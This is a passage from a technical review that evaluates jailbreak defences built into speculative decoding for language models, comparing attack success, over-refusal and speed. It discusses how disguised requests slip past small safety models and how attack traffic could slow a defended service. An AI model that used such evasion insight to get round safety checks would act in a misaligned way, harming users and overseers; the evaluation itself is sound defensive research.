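SecDecoding's implementation also seems inefficient. On Llama 3, SecDecoding without speculation added about 300 milliseconds per token for two passes of a 1-billion-parameter model, while the 70-billion-parameter target needed 139 milliseconds. A better implementation might be considerably faster. The printed algorithm for the speculative version returns the accepted tokens but has no step for replacing a rejected one, which the exact rule requires. The paper calls the acceleration theoretically lossless, which holds only if the code includes that step. Even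 then, the output would match SecDecoding's adjusted distribution, not the target model's.

Xu and colleagues also found different safety results on the two models. On Qwen3-32B, SecDecoding lowered the average ASR from 65 to 22 percent but raised the over-refusal rate from 1 to 42 percent. On the DeepSeek model it gave no protection, with an ASR of 53 percent, against 51 percent without a defence. Both are reasoning models, which may generate hundreds of thinking tokens before they answer. By the hundredth token, α can be at most 0.07, so the safety signal may have faded before the answer begins. This fading doesn't explain why the method worked so much better on Qwen, but the small models may have differed in how well they recognised these attacks.

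### What the small model needs

The small and large models have to use the same vocabulary, since the system compares their probabilities token by token, but they can come from different developers. TinyLlama works with Llama 2 because it uses the same tokenizer. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried guiding Qwen2 models with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They converted each Llama token to text, split it into Qwen tokens and divided its probability among them. The average ASR over seven attacks was 3 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5 percent on the 72-billion-parameter one. They reported no speeds for this version, and it is unclear how well it would work with speculative decoding. *Multi-Draft On-Policy Distillation for Diffusion Drafters* (2026) notes that the exact rule needs the probabilities the system actually used to draw each token. The converted probabilities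 are only approximations.

The same paper says that SecDecoding can protect closed models such as GPT-3.5 when the provider reveals the probabilities of the top five tokens. The evidence for this is doubtful because, for five attacks, the GPT-3.5 figures for no defence, SecDecoding and two other defences are identical to those for Qwen2-7B. Two models are very unlikely to produce all the same numbers, so the authors may have copied part of the wrong table.

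Similar writing styles matter because SSD can't distinguish differences in safety from differences in wording. If the large model opens with "There are many" and the small one with "Of course! I'm happy to help", most of their first seven tokens may differ even though the request is harmless. Three mismatches in a block are enough to switch SSD to Union, where the small model has far more influence. The rejected tokens also slow generation. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that a difference in conversational style is why SSD protected Vicuna less well than other defences did.

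SecDecoding has a related weakness. If the small expert is more likely to refuse with "I'm sorry" and the large model with "I can't", the adjustment can lower the probability of both and move a harmful continuation up the ranking. Wang, Liu and colleagues observed this when they combined models from different families, but they describe it as uncommon.

Above all, the small model has to recognise that a request is harmful. If neither model recognises a disguised request as harmful, both comply, so SSD measures a high match ratio, stays in Intersection and generates the harmful answer at full speed. SecDecoding fails in a similar way because its two small models give similar scores, and the safety signal almost disappears. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this dependence their method's main limitation.

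*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) trains only the draft model towards human preferences and then changes the acceptance rule. In theory, the output follows the distribution the large model would have had after the same kind of training. This holds only if the draft model is well aligned, and the paper warns that a draft model aligned for one task may do poorly on others.

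Small models may fail to recognise many attacks. The ordinary draft models in Zhang and colleagues' study resisted only 10 to 20 percent of jailbreaks. Safety training should improve on that, but neither the SSD paper nor the SecDecoding paper reports how well its small expert resists attacks by itself, or tests attacks designed to deceive it. An operator could run the expert alone on the attack prompts before relying on it, which would take little compute for a model this small.

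## Can safety checks be built into the verification step?

A safety check can run in the same pass in which the target model verifies the draft, so it adds very little time. The best-tested method, SafeSpec, took about 4 percent longer on harmless prompts than the same fast system without the check. Deciding what to do when the check flags a problem is harder, because the detector raises many false alarms.

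### Why the check costs so little

When the target model processes a draft, it calculates a hidden state for each token, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text up to that point. The model uses these numbers to predict the next token, and a small classifier can use them to estimate whether the text is harmful, as Anthropic's linear probes do. A separate guard model would have to process the whole text itself. In SafeSpec's tests on Qwen3-32B, the classifier has 13 million parameters, 0.04 percent as many as the target model.

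Speculative decoding also makes such a check more useful. The target model processes several tokens before the system accepts them, so the system can discard harmful text before the user sees it.

SecureSD, the method from Zhang and colleagues, also works inside the verification step, but it has no classifier to recognise harmful text.

### Root Defence Strategies: choosing tokens with a classifier

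Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then applied it to the model's answers token by token. Surprisingly, after a harmful request, the words of a refusal often scored as more harmful than the words of a compliant answer. The classifier may be detecting whether the model is treating the request as harmful, which would be most obvious while it refuses.

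Their method, RDS, uses this pattern to choose each token.

1. The model lists its most probable next tokens.
2. A small drafting head, of the type used in EAGLE, predicts the hidden state that each candidate would lead to.
3. The classifier scores each predicted hidden state.
4. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as choosing the least harmful token, but in their formula a high score means that the hidden state resembles those for harmful requests. The formula makes sense only because refusals score higher. RDS can't start a refusal if no suitable word is on the list, but it can change direction partway through a sentence. When asked for the best way to steal a car, it began as if to comply and then wrote that doing so was "not advisable".

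Without a defence, Vicuna-7B complied with 42.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 7.0 percent with SafeDecoding and 5.3 percent with RDS. On XSTest, it refused 4 percent of the harmless prompts without a defence, 64 percent with SafeDecoding and none with RDS. The harmful requests came from three standard collections and were mostly undisguised, so these results are weak evidence of how well either defence resists jailbreaks.

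The table shows the speeds that Zeng and colleagues measured, in tokens per second.

| Model | No defence | RDS without the drafting head | RDS | RDS compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 41.7 | 21.3 | 73.2 | 1.8x |
| Vicuna 13B | 31.7 | 16.9 | 78.3 | 2.5x |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.3 | 21.0 | 97.8 | 2.3x |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 22.3 | 70.0 | 1.8x |
| Qwen2 7B | 34.6 | 20.4 | 73.5 | 2.1x |

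Without the drafting head, RDS needs the full model to calculate the candidates' hidden states, which roughly halves its speed. The claimed speedup of 2.12 to 3.09 times mixes baselines. The lower figure compares RDS with undefended decoding on Qwen2, and the upper one compares it with SafeDecoding on Vicuna 13B. The experiments also don't include speculative decoding without a defence, so they can't show how much time the safety check adds. Oddly, RDS ran faster on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna than on the 7-billion-parameter one.

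Unlike standard speculative decoding, RDS uses the drafting head in place of most of the target model's layers, and the paper describes no step in which the target model verifies the result. Read literally, the paper's summary formula means that the head writes the whole answer after the target model reads the prompt. That should damage quality badly, but Vicuna 13B's average Just-Eval score fell only from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5, so the code may do more than the paper describes. Either way, RDS shows that a drafting head can make a token-level classifier fast enough to be practical, but it doesn't show that the classifier works as part of verification.

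### SpecReason: checking a whole step at a time

SafeSpec uses a different form of verification from the token-by-token rules described so far. It builds on a method that Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed for reasoning models in *SpecReason*.

A small reasoning model writes the next step, such as a sentence or a calculation. The target model is then given a short prompt to rate the step's usefulness from 0 to 9. If the score reaches a threshold, for example 7, the system keeps the step. Otherwise, the target model writes the step itself. The scoring prompt adds only about 70 tokens, which the target model processes in a single pass that takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

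SpecReason is a form of relaxed verification because it judges a step's content rather than its exact wording. Suppose the small model writes "9/s + t/60 = 4", but the target model would first have assigned t/60 to its own variable. Exact verification rejects the draft at the first token that differs, while SpecReason can accept it because the equation means the same thing. *ConfSpec* (2026) compares SpecReason with other ways of checking whole steps, including one that uses a separate language model to judge whether two steps are equivalent.

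Pan and colleagues measured speedups of 1.4 to 3.0 times over ordinary generation with SpecReason. Accuracy also rose by 0.4 to 9.0 percent, mainly because the small models wrote shorter reasoning and the tests cut reasoning off at 8,192 tokens. For one pair of models on AIME competition problems, SpecReason's accuracy advantage was 16.2 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 4.7 percent with a limit of 8,192, and it might disappear with no limit.

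The threshold determines how much accuracy the operator gives up for speed. On a sample of AIME problems, raising it from 3 to 7 increased accuracy from 22.3 to 39.3 percent but also increased the average time from 109 to 262 seconds. Pan and colleagues also had the target model write the first steps, much as SecureSD verifies the first tokens strictly. When it wrote the first 40, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 37.3 percent and the time rose from 270 to 293 seconds.

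### How SafeSpec adds a safety score

Xu and colleagues kept SpecReason's drafting and quality score and added a "safety head" to the target model. The head is a two-layer neural network that converts a hidden state into a safety score from 0 to 1. SafeSpec generates text as follows.

1. The draft model writes the next segment, usually one reasoning step.
2. The target model reads the segment and the quality-scoring prompt in one pass. The safety head uses the hidden state at the segment's last token, which comes before the scoring prompt, so the prompt can't affect the safety score.
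3. If the safety score is at least 0.4 and the quality score is 9, the system keeps the segment.
4. If the safety score is at least 0.4 but the quality score is below 9, the target model writes the segment itself.
5. If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the segment and inserts a reflection prompt. The draft model then writes 20 new candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score.

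The reflection prompt is a first-person sentence, written as if the model had stopped to think. It tells the model to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to end with a refusal. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a similar defence that interrupts generation to ask the model whether its own text is harmful.

The safety score is necessary because the quality prompt covers only correctness and logic. An accurate step in a set of dangerous instructions could score 9 for quality.

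To train the safety head, Xu and colleagues collected answers from both models to 511 harmful requests, 520 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. They split each answer into steps. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model built to classify harmful text, then labelled the text up to the end of each step as safe or unsafe. The head learned to predict these labels, including some of the guard model's mistakes, while the target model's parameters stayed fixed.

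The procedure has two possible gaps. When the target model rewrites a segment in step 4, the paper doesn't describe a safety check on the new version. The head might detect the problem when it processes the next segment, but by then the harmful segment is already part of the answer, and the system goes back only one step. In step 5, even the best of the 20 candidates may score below 0.4. The system limits how often it can retry a step, so it sometimes has to continue with a candidate it has rated unsafe.

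### Will one of 20 candidates be safe?

Xu and colleagues justify the 20 candidates with a simple formula. If each candidate is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of K candidates is safe is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each of K = 20 candidates independently has probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one is safe is 88 percent when p is 0.1, but only 18 percent when p is 0.01. SafeSpec therefore deletes the suspicious segment and adds a reflection prompt before it draws the candidates, since both steps should make a safe continuation more likely.

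The formula assumes that the candidates are independent. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the draft model draws each candidate separately from the same distribution. But the formula doesn't work if p is an average over many prompts. Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the attacks and zero for the rest. The average is 0.1, for which the formula gives 88 percent. The system would find a safe candidate for only 49 percent of the attacks, because extra candidates don't help when the draft model never produces a safe one.

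"Safe" also means only that the safety head gave a score of at least 0.4. Choosing the highest of 20 scores tends to select candidates that the head scored too high. If the head wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful candidates, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one in a set of 20 harmful candidates.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that these limits matter. When SafeSpec on Qwen3-32B drew 20 new candidates, 7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 27 percent when it drew only one. If each candidate independently had a 73 percent chance of stopping any attack, practically none would succeed with 20. This comparison is rough, because the formula describes a single step, while an attack succeeds or fails over a whole answer. Still, some of the remaining attacks probably succeed because the safety head never detects them, in which case the system draws no new candidates.

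### What SafeSpec achieved

The table compares SafeSpec with several alternatives on the seven jailbreak attacks described earlier. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, and speed is measured relative to ordinary generation on mathematics and science questions.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: ASR | Over-refusal | Speed | DeepSeek-R1 70B: ASR | Over-refusal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% | 1.00x | 51% | 3% | 1.00x |
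| SpecReason | 67% | 8% | 2.14x | 57% | 0% | 1.81x |
| SpecReason with Self-Reminder | 34% | 4% | 2.18x | 35% | 8% | 1.94x |
| SafeDecoding | 32% | 20% | 0.82x | 9% | 16% | 0.78x |
| SecDecoding | 22% | 42% | 0.61x | 53% | 3% | 0.57x |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06x | 7% | 12% | 1.76x |

SafeSpec had the lowest attack success rate on both models and was nearly as fast as SpecReason alone. Xu and colleagues also timed SpecReason without a defence, so we can tell how much time the safety features add. This wasn't possible for SSD or SecDecoding. On harmless prompts, the safety features add 4 percent to the time on Qwen and 3 percent on DeepSeek. Generation is much slower on attacks, where the system often has to draw new candidates.

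According to its abstract, SafeSpec reduces attack success rates "by 15%" on Qwen3-32B. This is the percentage-point difference between SafeSpec (7 percent) and SecDecoding (22 percent), the strongest of the other defences in the main comparison. Compared with no defence, the reduction is 58 points, so the abstract makes the method sound less effective than the results suggest.

SafeSpec's safety advantage over SecDecoding comes entirely from two of the seven attacks, DeepInception and H-CoT. These succeeded 57 and 62 percent of the time against SecDecoding, but only 4 and 8 percent of the time against SafeSpec. On the other five attacks, the two methods were almost equal, averaging 7 and 8 percent. The jailbreak prompts used to train the safety head also came from DeepInception. SafeSpec's lower over-refusal rate and higher speed are therefore clearer advantages over SecDecoding than its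 general protection against attacks.

On DeepSeek, SafeSpec beat SafeDecoding by only 2 points, a difference too small to be sure of with 650 prompts, but it was more than twice as fast. With a larger draft model for Qwen (4 billion parameters), SafeSpec had an attack success rate of 5 percent and ran at 1.95x speed.

Self-Reminder, a simple method that adds a prompt instruction to behave responsibly, also cut SpecReason's attack success rate on Qwen from 67 to 34 percent without slowing it down. An operator who can't train a safety head could use it immediately, although about a third of the attacks would still succeed.

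### Why the safety head can't simply block answers

Xu and colleagues removed parts of SafeSpec to measure how much each contributes. They also tried a version that refuses as soon as the safety head gives a low score.

| Version | Qwen3-32B: ASR | Over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1 70B: ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| One new candidate instead of 20 | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
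| No reflection prompt | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Immediate refusal | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |

The reflection prompt matters most, since one candidate with it worked better than 20 without it. With 20 candidates and no reflection prompt, 44 percent of attacks on Qwen still succeeded, presumably because most of the candidates continued the same harmful answer.

The immediate-refusal version stopped nearly every attack but also refused 73 percent of the harmless prompts, partly because the head checks every segment. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless segments, an answer with 25 segments would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm is much less harmful in the full system, because the model can conclude that the request is acceptable and continue.

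These figures are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Xu and colleagues report that SafeSpec drew new candidates an average of 0.32 times per XSTest prompt, so at most 32 percent of the prompts can have caused an alarm. That is far too few to explain a refusal rate of 73 percent, given that SpecReason alone refused only 8 percent. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the safety head's true rate of false alarms remains unclear.

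Xu and colleagues also tested a common alternative, in which a separate guard model with 0.6 billion parameters checks the finished answer and replaces it with a fixed refusal if it seems harmful. This lowered the attack success rate to 2 percent on Qwen and 3 percent on DeepSeek, but the over-refusal rate was 22 percent on Qwen and 25 percent on DeepSeek. The guard model stopped more attacks than SafeSpec but refused about twice as many harmless prompts.

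This comparison is incomplete because the paper gives no speed for the guard model. A model that small should need little time to read an answer, so an operator could probably combine it with SpecReason or exact speculative decoding and keep most of the speedup. Xu and colleagues point out that the guard model uses more memory than the safety head, but at 16 bits per parameter it needs only about 1.2 gigabytes, while the target model needs 64 gigabytes. Its main disadvantage is that, like any check on a finished answer, it makes the user wait. It would also be useful to test a guard model that triggers a reflection prompt instead of a refusal, since this reduced over-refusal for the safety head and might do the same here.

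### What SpecReason gives up compared with exact verification

SafeSpec builds on SpecReason, so it doesn't preserve the target model's distribution even when the safety head flags nothing. The next table compares SpecReason with exact speculative decoding, both without a defence.

| Models | ASR | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 1.7B draft | 65% → 67% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 76% | 55% → 53% | 1.38x → 2.14x |
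| Qwen3-32B, 4B draft | 65% → 59% | 98% → 96% | 78% → 76% | 54% → 55% | 1.29x → 2.02x |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, 8B draft | 50% → 57% | 94% → 90% | 65% → 62% | 60% → 60% | 1.70x → 1.81x |

On Qwen, SpecReason was over 50 percent faster and slightly less accurate on most tests, with no consistent effect on safety. On DeepSeek, it was only 6 percent faster, and the attack success rate rose by 7 points. More than half of that rise came from one attack, H-CoT, which the researchers tested with only 50 prompts.

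Safety fell by less than the 17 points that Zhang and colleagues found for relaxed token-level rules. One likely reason is that these target models already complied with at least half of the attacks, so they had less safety to lose. The draft models may also be about as safe as the targets, but the paper doesn't report attack success rates for the draft models.

SafeSpec inherits SpecReason's lower accuracy. On DeepSeek, both scored 90 percent on GSM8K, compared with 98 percent for ordinary generation. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, citing Qwen's drop from 98 to 96 percent on GSM8K. Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 58 to 52 percent.

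A safety head could in principle also work with exact verification, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this combination. The output would follow the target model's distribution until the head flagged a safety problem, so harmless answers would rarely change. On Qwen, the speedup would be closer to 1.38 than to 2.06.

### Speculative Probing: using the drafting head as a classifier

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns a drafting head into a classifier without retraining it. Several recent models, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Preview, include a small extra layer for multi-token prediction. This layer has already processed the whole text to draft the next tokens, and the results are still in memory.

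Normally, the layer combines the target model's latest hidden state with the next token. The researchers replace that token with a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that they train for the task. A simple formula then converts the layer's output into a probability, such as the probability that a prompt is unsafe. They can run the layer up to five times in a row, with a different soft prompt each time. Training adjusts only the soft prompts and the final formula, about 18,000 numbers for Qwen3.5-27B with five prompts.

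They tested the method on four yes-or-no tasks. The table shows accuracy on Qwen3.5-27B with one soft prompt. The "single-state classifier" is a two-layer network that reads only the last token's hidden state, like SafeSpec's safety head. MultiMax reads every token's hidden state, which takes more computation.

| Task | Single-state classifier | MultiMax | Speculative Probing | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
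| Does the user's request contradict the system's instructions? | 81.7% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Does the reasoning go round in circles? | 88.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Does the reasoning explore several approaches? | 74.5% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Is the prompt unsafe? | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

On the safety task, accuracy rose to 78.2 percent with five soft prompts, compared with 74.5 and 67.3 percent for two dedicated guard models with 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers trained it on 10,000 examples from the same dataset and used the guard models without further training. The dataset's definition of "unsafe" is also broad. One example labelled unsafe is a question about whether Joe Biden is an idiot.

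The best evidence for Speculative Probing comes from a second set of safety prompts that the researchers didn't use for training. On Qwen3.5-9B, the version with two soft prompts scored 79.0 percent on this set, while MultiMax fell from 80.5 to 69.0 percent and the single-state classifier fell from 74.1 to 69.0 percent. SafeSpec's safety head may also do worse on attacks unlike those in its training data.

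The method depends on the quality of the drafting head. With MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose drafting head was trained after the main model was finished, accuracy on the safety task was only about 65 percent. This may be partly due to the target model itself, because the other classifiers also did poorly on it.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov estimate from operation counts that each additional classifier adds less than 1 percent to the computation. They didn't time the method on a running server. The classifier doesn't affect the acceptance rate, because it uses a temporary copy of the layer's memory and runs only on text that the target model has already verified.

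### Detecting harm is not the same as preventing it

Speculative Probing only detects problems. In the safety task, it classified the user's prompt, not the model's answer, and the researchers didn't test what a system should do with the result. The classifier runs on text only after verification, so a system that displays words as it generates them may already have shown that text to the user. SafeSpec checks each segment before accepting it, so it can still remove a harmful one.

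Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading for a system that acts on every flagged prompt. Half of the prompts in the safety test were unsafe, whereas most real traffic is harmless. Suppose 1 percent of real prompts are unsafe and the classifier is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would correctly flag 78 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 2,178 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged prompt would be unacceptable, but the system could send them to a more accurate guard model or add a reflection prompt. Wrongly flagged prompts would account for most of the time those extra steps take, since they would outnumber correctly flagged ones by about 28 to 1.

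## How should speed be measured, and against which baseline?

The measured speed of a safe decoding method is informative only when compared with the speed of the same fast system without the defence. Many papers instead compare it with ordinary decoding, which attributes the speedup from speculative decoding to the defence. The prompts, answer length and server load also affect measured speed, sometimes more than the defence does.

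### Four systems to compare

A fair test runs the target model with ordinary ("plain") decoding and with speculative decoding, each with and without the defence, on the same prompts and hardware. Which two of these four systems to compare depends on the question.

| Question | Times to divide | SafeSpec, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the whole package than plain decoding? | Plain undefended ÷ speculative defended | 2.06 |
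| How much time does safety add if the operator already uses speculation? | Speculative defended ÷ speculative undefended | 1.04 |
| How much time does safety add without speculation? | Plain defended ÷ plain undefended | Not measured |
| How much does speculation help once the defence is on? | Plain defended ÷ speculative defended | Not measured |

Xu and colleagues measured a 2.06x speedup for SafeSpec, but SpecReason, the fast method it builds on, reached 2.14x without a defence. The safety features therefore add only about 4 percent to SpecReason's running time.

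The speculative baseline also matters. Exact speculative decoding reached a 1.38x speedup with the same two models, so SafeSpec, at 2.06x, is 49 percent faster. That gain comes from SpecReason's looser verification, not from the safety features. The 2.06x is the product of 1.38 for exact speculation, 1.55 for looser verification and 0.96 for the safety features.

Few papers time all four systems. The next table shows speeds relative to plain undefended decoding. RPO, like Self-Reminder, is a prompt defence. It adds an optimised safety suffix to the user's request.

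| Defence | Speculative, undefended | Plain, defended | Speculative, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSpec | 2.14 | – | 2.06 |
| Self-Reminder | 2.14 | 1.07 | 2.18 |
| RPO | 2.14 | 1.16 | 2.21 |
| SafeDecoding | 2.14 | 0.82 | – |
| SecDecoding, in the SafeSpec tests | 2.14 | 0.61 | – |
| SecDecoding, in its developers' tests | – | 0.68 | 1.51 |
| SSD, on Llama 2 13B | – | – | 1.41 |

The first five rows come from the SafeSpec tests on Qwen3-32B. The last two use other models and prompts, so their speeds aren't comparable with the rest.

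SafeSpec's reported speed is 2.5 times SafeDecoding's (2.06 against 0.82), but SafeDecoding apparently ran without speculation. When each method is compared with its own undefended baseline, SafeSpec adds 4 percent to the time, SafeDecoding 22 percent and SecDecoding 64 percent. SafeSpec still adds the least, but its advantage over SafeDecoding is much smaller than the gap in reported speeds.

Nobody seems to have timed SafeDecoding on top of SpecReason, but the combined speed can be roughly estimated. If SafeDecoding still added 22 percent to the time, the combination would run at about 1.75x. If it added the same number of seconds as it does without SpecReason, the speed would be about 1.46x, because those seconds would be a larger share of a shorter total.

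There are figures for all four systems with each of the two prompt defences, Self-Reminder and RPO. Speculation makes decoding 2.04 times as fast with Self-Reminder and 1.91 times as fast with RPO, compared with 2.14 times with no defence, so neither interferes much with speculation. Both defences also made plain decoding faster, by 7 and 16 percent. Extra text in the prompt can't make the model run faster, so the answers probably got shorter. If so, changes in answer length can affect measured speed more than SafeSpec's safety features, which seem to slow decoding by 4 percent.

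### What time per token leaves out

The average token generation time ratio (ATGR) compares time per token with and without a defence, to remove the effect of answer length. This is useful because length can vary even when the decoding method stays the same. In *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 500 chat prompts through a Llama 3.1 model at different batch sizes (the number of requests the server processes together). Even with greedy decoding and no speculation, the average answer length varied by up to 9 percent, from 674 to 737 tokens, which they attribute to rounding differences. They therefore measured tokens per second instead of total time.

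However, a safety defence changes the length of answers by design, and ATGR doesn't measure this. Suppose a model needs 30 milliseconds per token and a defence raises this to 33. The ATGR is 1.10 whether the answer is a 20-token refusal that takes 0.7 seconds or a 500-token explanation that takes 16.5. If the defence replaces a 400-token harmful answer with a 40-token refusal, the request takes 1.3 seconds instead of 12. If another defence adds no time per token but makes harmless answers 30 percent longer with warnings, users wait 30 percent longer even though the ATGR is 1.00.

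The definition also doesn't specify how to average across responses. If a 20-token refusal takes 60 milliseconds per token and a 980-token answer takes 30, the average of the two rates is 45 milliseconds per token, but total time divided by total tokens is 30.6. Averaging the rates gives a short refusal as much weight as a long answer, which matters for defences that spend extra time on the prompt or the first few tokens.

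The choice of test prompts can also distort measured speed. Wang, Zhu and Cheng say the prompts in SSD's speed test simulate "diverse real-world scenarios", but 30 of the 50 were attacks.

Suppose for simplicity that SSD's ratio of 0.71 on Llama 2 13B is a plain average over prompts. It could come from 0.60 on harmless prompts and 0.78 on attacks, or from 0.85 on harmless prompts and 0.62 on attacks. An operator with almost no attacks would get a speedup of 1.67 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. It's hard to guess which case is closer to the truth, because the two models agree less often on harmful requests, which slows decoding, but SSD then relies more on the small model, which speeds it up again.

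### Time per request, first token, throughput and hidden tokens

Total time per request includes everything the user waits for, such as prompt checks, longer answers and retries. But it is noisy because answer length varies randomly, so a test needs many prompts and should report the average length of refusals and ordinary answers separately.

Defences can rank differently on time to first token than on total time. Suppose an answer starts after 0.3 seconds and takes 12.3 seconds in total. A defence that adds 10 percent to the time for each token raises the total to 13.5 seconds, but the text still starts to appear almost at once. A half-second check on the finished answer raises the total to only 12.8 seconds, but the user sees nothing until then.

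Throughput is the usual measure of speed for the server as a whole. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for speculative decoding, distinguishes it from the tokens per second that a single user receives. A larger batch usually raises throughput but slows the output each user receives.

Higher throughput can also make some users wait much longer. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) compares two ways of grouping requests. One had 2 to 14 percent more throughput, but its 90th and 99th percentile waiting times (the times within which 90 and 99 percent of requests finish) were 1.5 to 7.7 times as long, because requests had to wait for others of the same length. A defence that rarely intervenes but takes a long time when it does could also make some requests much slower, so reporting only an average isn't enough.

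Counting "defence tokens" would capture work that timing on a lightly used server does not reveal. The system reads or generates these tokens for the defence, and they never reach the user. SafeSpec draws 20 new candidate segments each time it detects a problem. Xu and colleagues recorded an average of 3.81 detections per jailbreak prompt, or about 76 candidates, of which the system discards at least 72. Harmless prompts average 0.04 detections, or less than one extra candidate each. Defence tokens should be counted separately for each model, since a token from a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes far less computation than one from a 32-billion-parameter model.

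### How speed depends on the prompts

The speedups that Zhang and colleagues measured for exact speculative decoding are about as low on prompt injections as on jailbreaks.

| Prompts | Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | Llama 3, 1B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Prompt injections | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| HumanEval programming | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 1.81 | 1.76 |

A defended Qwen system that runs at 1.00x has lost 5 percent of its speed to the defence if the prompts are jailbreaks, but 45 percent if they are mathematics problems. Measuring how much a defence slows a system therefore requires running the defended and undefended systems on the same kind of prompt.

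The style of the text may also contribute to the low speeds on attacks, alongside disagreement between the two models over whether to refuse. Abramovich and colleagues measured how many tokens each round of speculation produces in 11 subject areas, using ten combinations of model and drafting method. Role play produced the fewest tokens per round in eight of the ten combinations. With Llama 3.3 70B and an EAGLE-3 drafting head, rounds averaged 3.00 tokens on programming and 2.04 on role play. Many jailbreaks use role play, so they might slow speculation even if both models comply.

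SafeSpec's speed also varies with the prompts, mostly because of its alarms.

| Prompts | Alarms per prompt | Speed relative to plain undefended decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 0.04 | 2.06x |
| XSTest (harmless but dangerous-sounding) | 0.32 | 1.83x |
| Jailbreaks | 3.81 | 0.87x |

When the speeds are converted to times, each alarm seems to add about a fifth of the time that plain decoding needs for a whole answer. At that rate, around three alarms cancel the speedup. The estimate is rough because the three kinds of prompt lead to answers of different lengths. It still supports the claim that safety adds little time on harmless prompts, since 0.04 alarms would add only about 2 percent to SpecReason's time.

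It is less clear how much safety slows decoding on jailbreaks, because Xu and colleagues report SpecReason's speed only for the mathematics and science questions. If SpecReason also reached 2.14x on jailbreaks, SafeSpec would take about 2.5 times as long as SpecReason on them.

### Working out the speed for mixed traffic

An operator can combine the separate figures into an estimate for their own traffic. Let f be the share of requests that are attacks, and assume that harmless requests and attacks take equally long with plain decoding. With SafeSpec, a harmless request then takes 1/2.06 of that time and an attack takes 1/0.87. The overall speedup is

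1 / ((1 − f)/2.06 + f/0.87)

| Share of attacks | Overall speedup | Share of processing time spent on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.06 | 0% |
| 1% | 2.03 | 2% |
| 10% | 1.81 | 21% |
| 25% | 1.54 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 70% |
| 77% | 1.00 | 89% |

When 10 percent of requests are attacks, averaging the speedups directly gives 1.94 instead of the correct 1.81, because the average doesn't account for how much longer the slow requests take.

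If attacks take longer than harmless requests even with plain decoding, f has to be the attacks' share of the plain decoding time. For example, if attacks make up 10 percent of requests and each takes twice as long as a harmless request, they account for 18 percent of the time, and the speedup falls to 1.65.

The break-even point also depends on the baseline. SafeSpec is faster than plain decoding until attacks make up about 77 percent of requests. If the baseline is exact speculative decoding at 1.38x, the break-even point would be about 36 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because exact speculative decoding would also slow down on attacks.

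### Is it fair to report attacks separately?

Xu and colleagues argue that speed on harmless prompts and protection against attacks should be reported as separate results. They compare SafeSpec to a firewall, which also slows down when it blocks a flood of malicious traffic. They point out that attacks are a small fraction of requests in normal use, so the harmless ones determine the overall speed. They add that a defence that stayed fast under attack would be either missing the attacks or skipping the recovery step.

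The first part of the argument holds for ordinary traffic. When 1 percent of prompts are attacks, the overall speedup is 2.03, almost the same as for harmless prompts alone. The last part goes too far, because a system that detects an attack and immediately writes a short refusal can be both fast and safe. SafeSpec avoids immediate refusals because its detector raises too many false alarms.

The firewall comparison also points to a weakness, because attackers choose how many requests they send and may only want to overload the service. By the figures above, each jailbreak prompt takes 2.4 times as long to process as a harmless one, even if the attack fails, as long as it sets off the alarm. The ratio may be higher on a busy server. If the system generates the 20 candidates in parallel, they may take little extra time on an idle processor, but they use capacity that could serve other users.

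A factor of 2.4 is modest, since anyone can also use up capacity by asking for very long answers. SafeSpec limits the number of retries per step, and an operator could also limit them per request or per user. Still, a paper that describes a slow path should report the most computation a single request can trigger, along with the average.

### How server load changes the speedup

*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how the speedup changes as a server gets busier and checks it against measurements from vLLM.

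They divide the time L that a request takes into a fixed part, C₁, and a part that grows with the number of requests in progress, B × C₂. According to Little's law, a standard result about queues, B equals the number of requests arriving per second, R, multiplied by L. Substituting this for B and solving for L gives

L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂)

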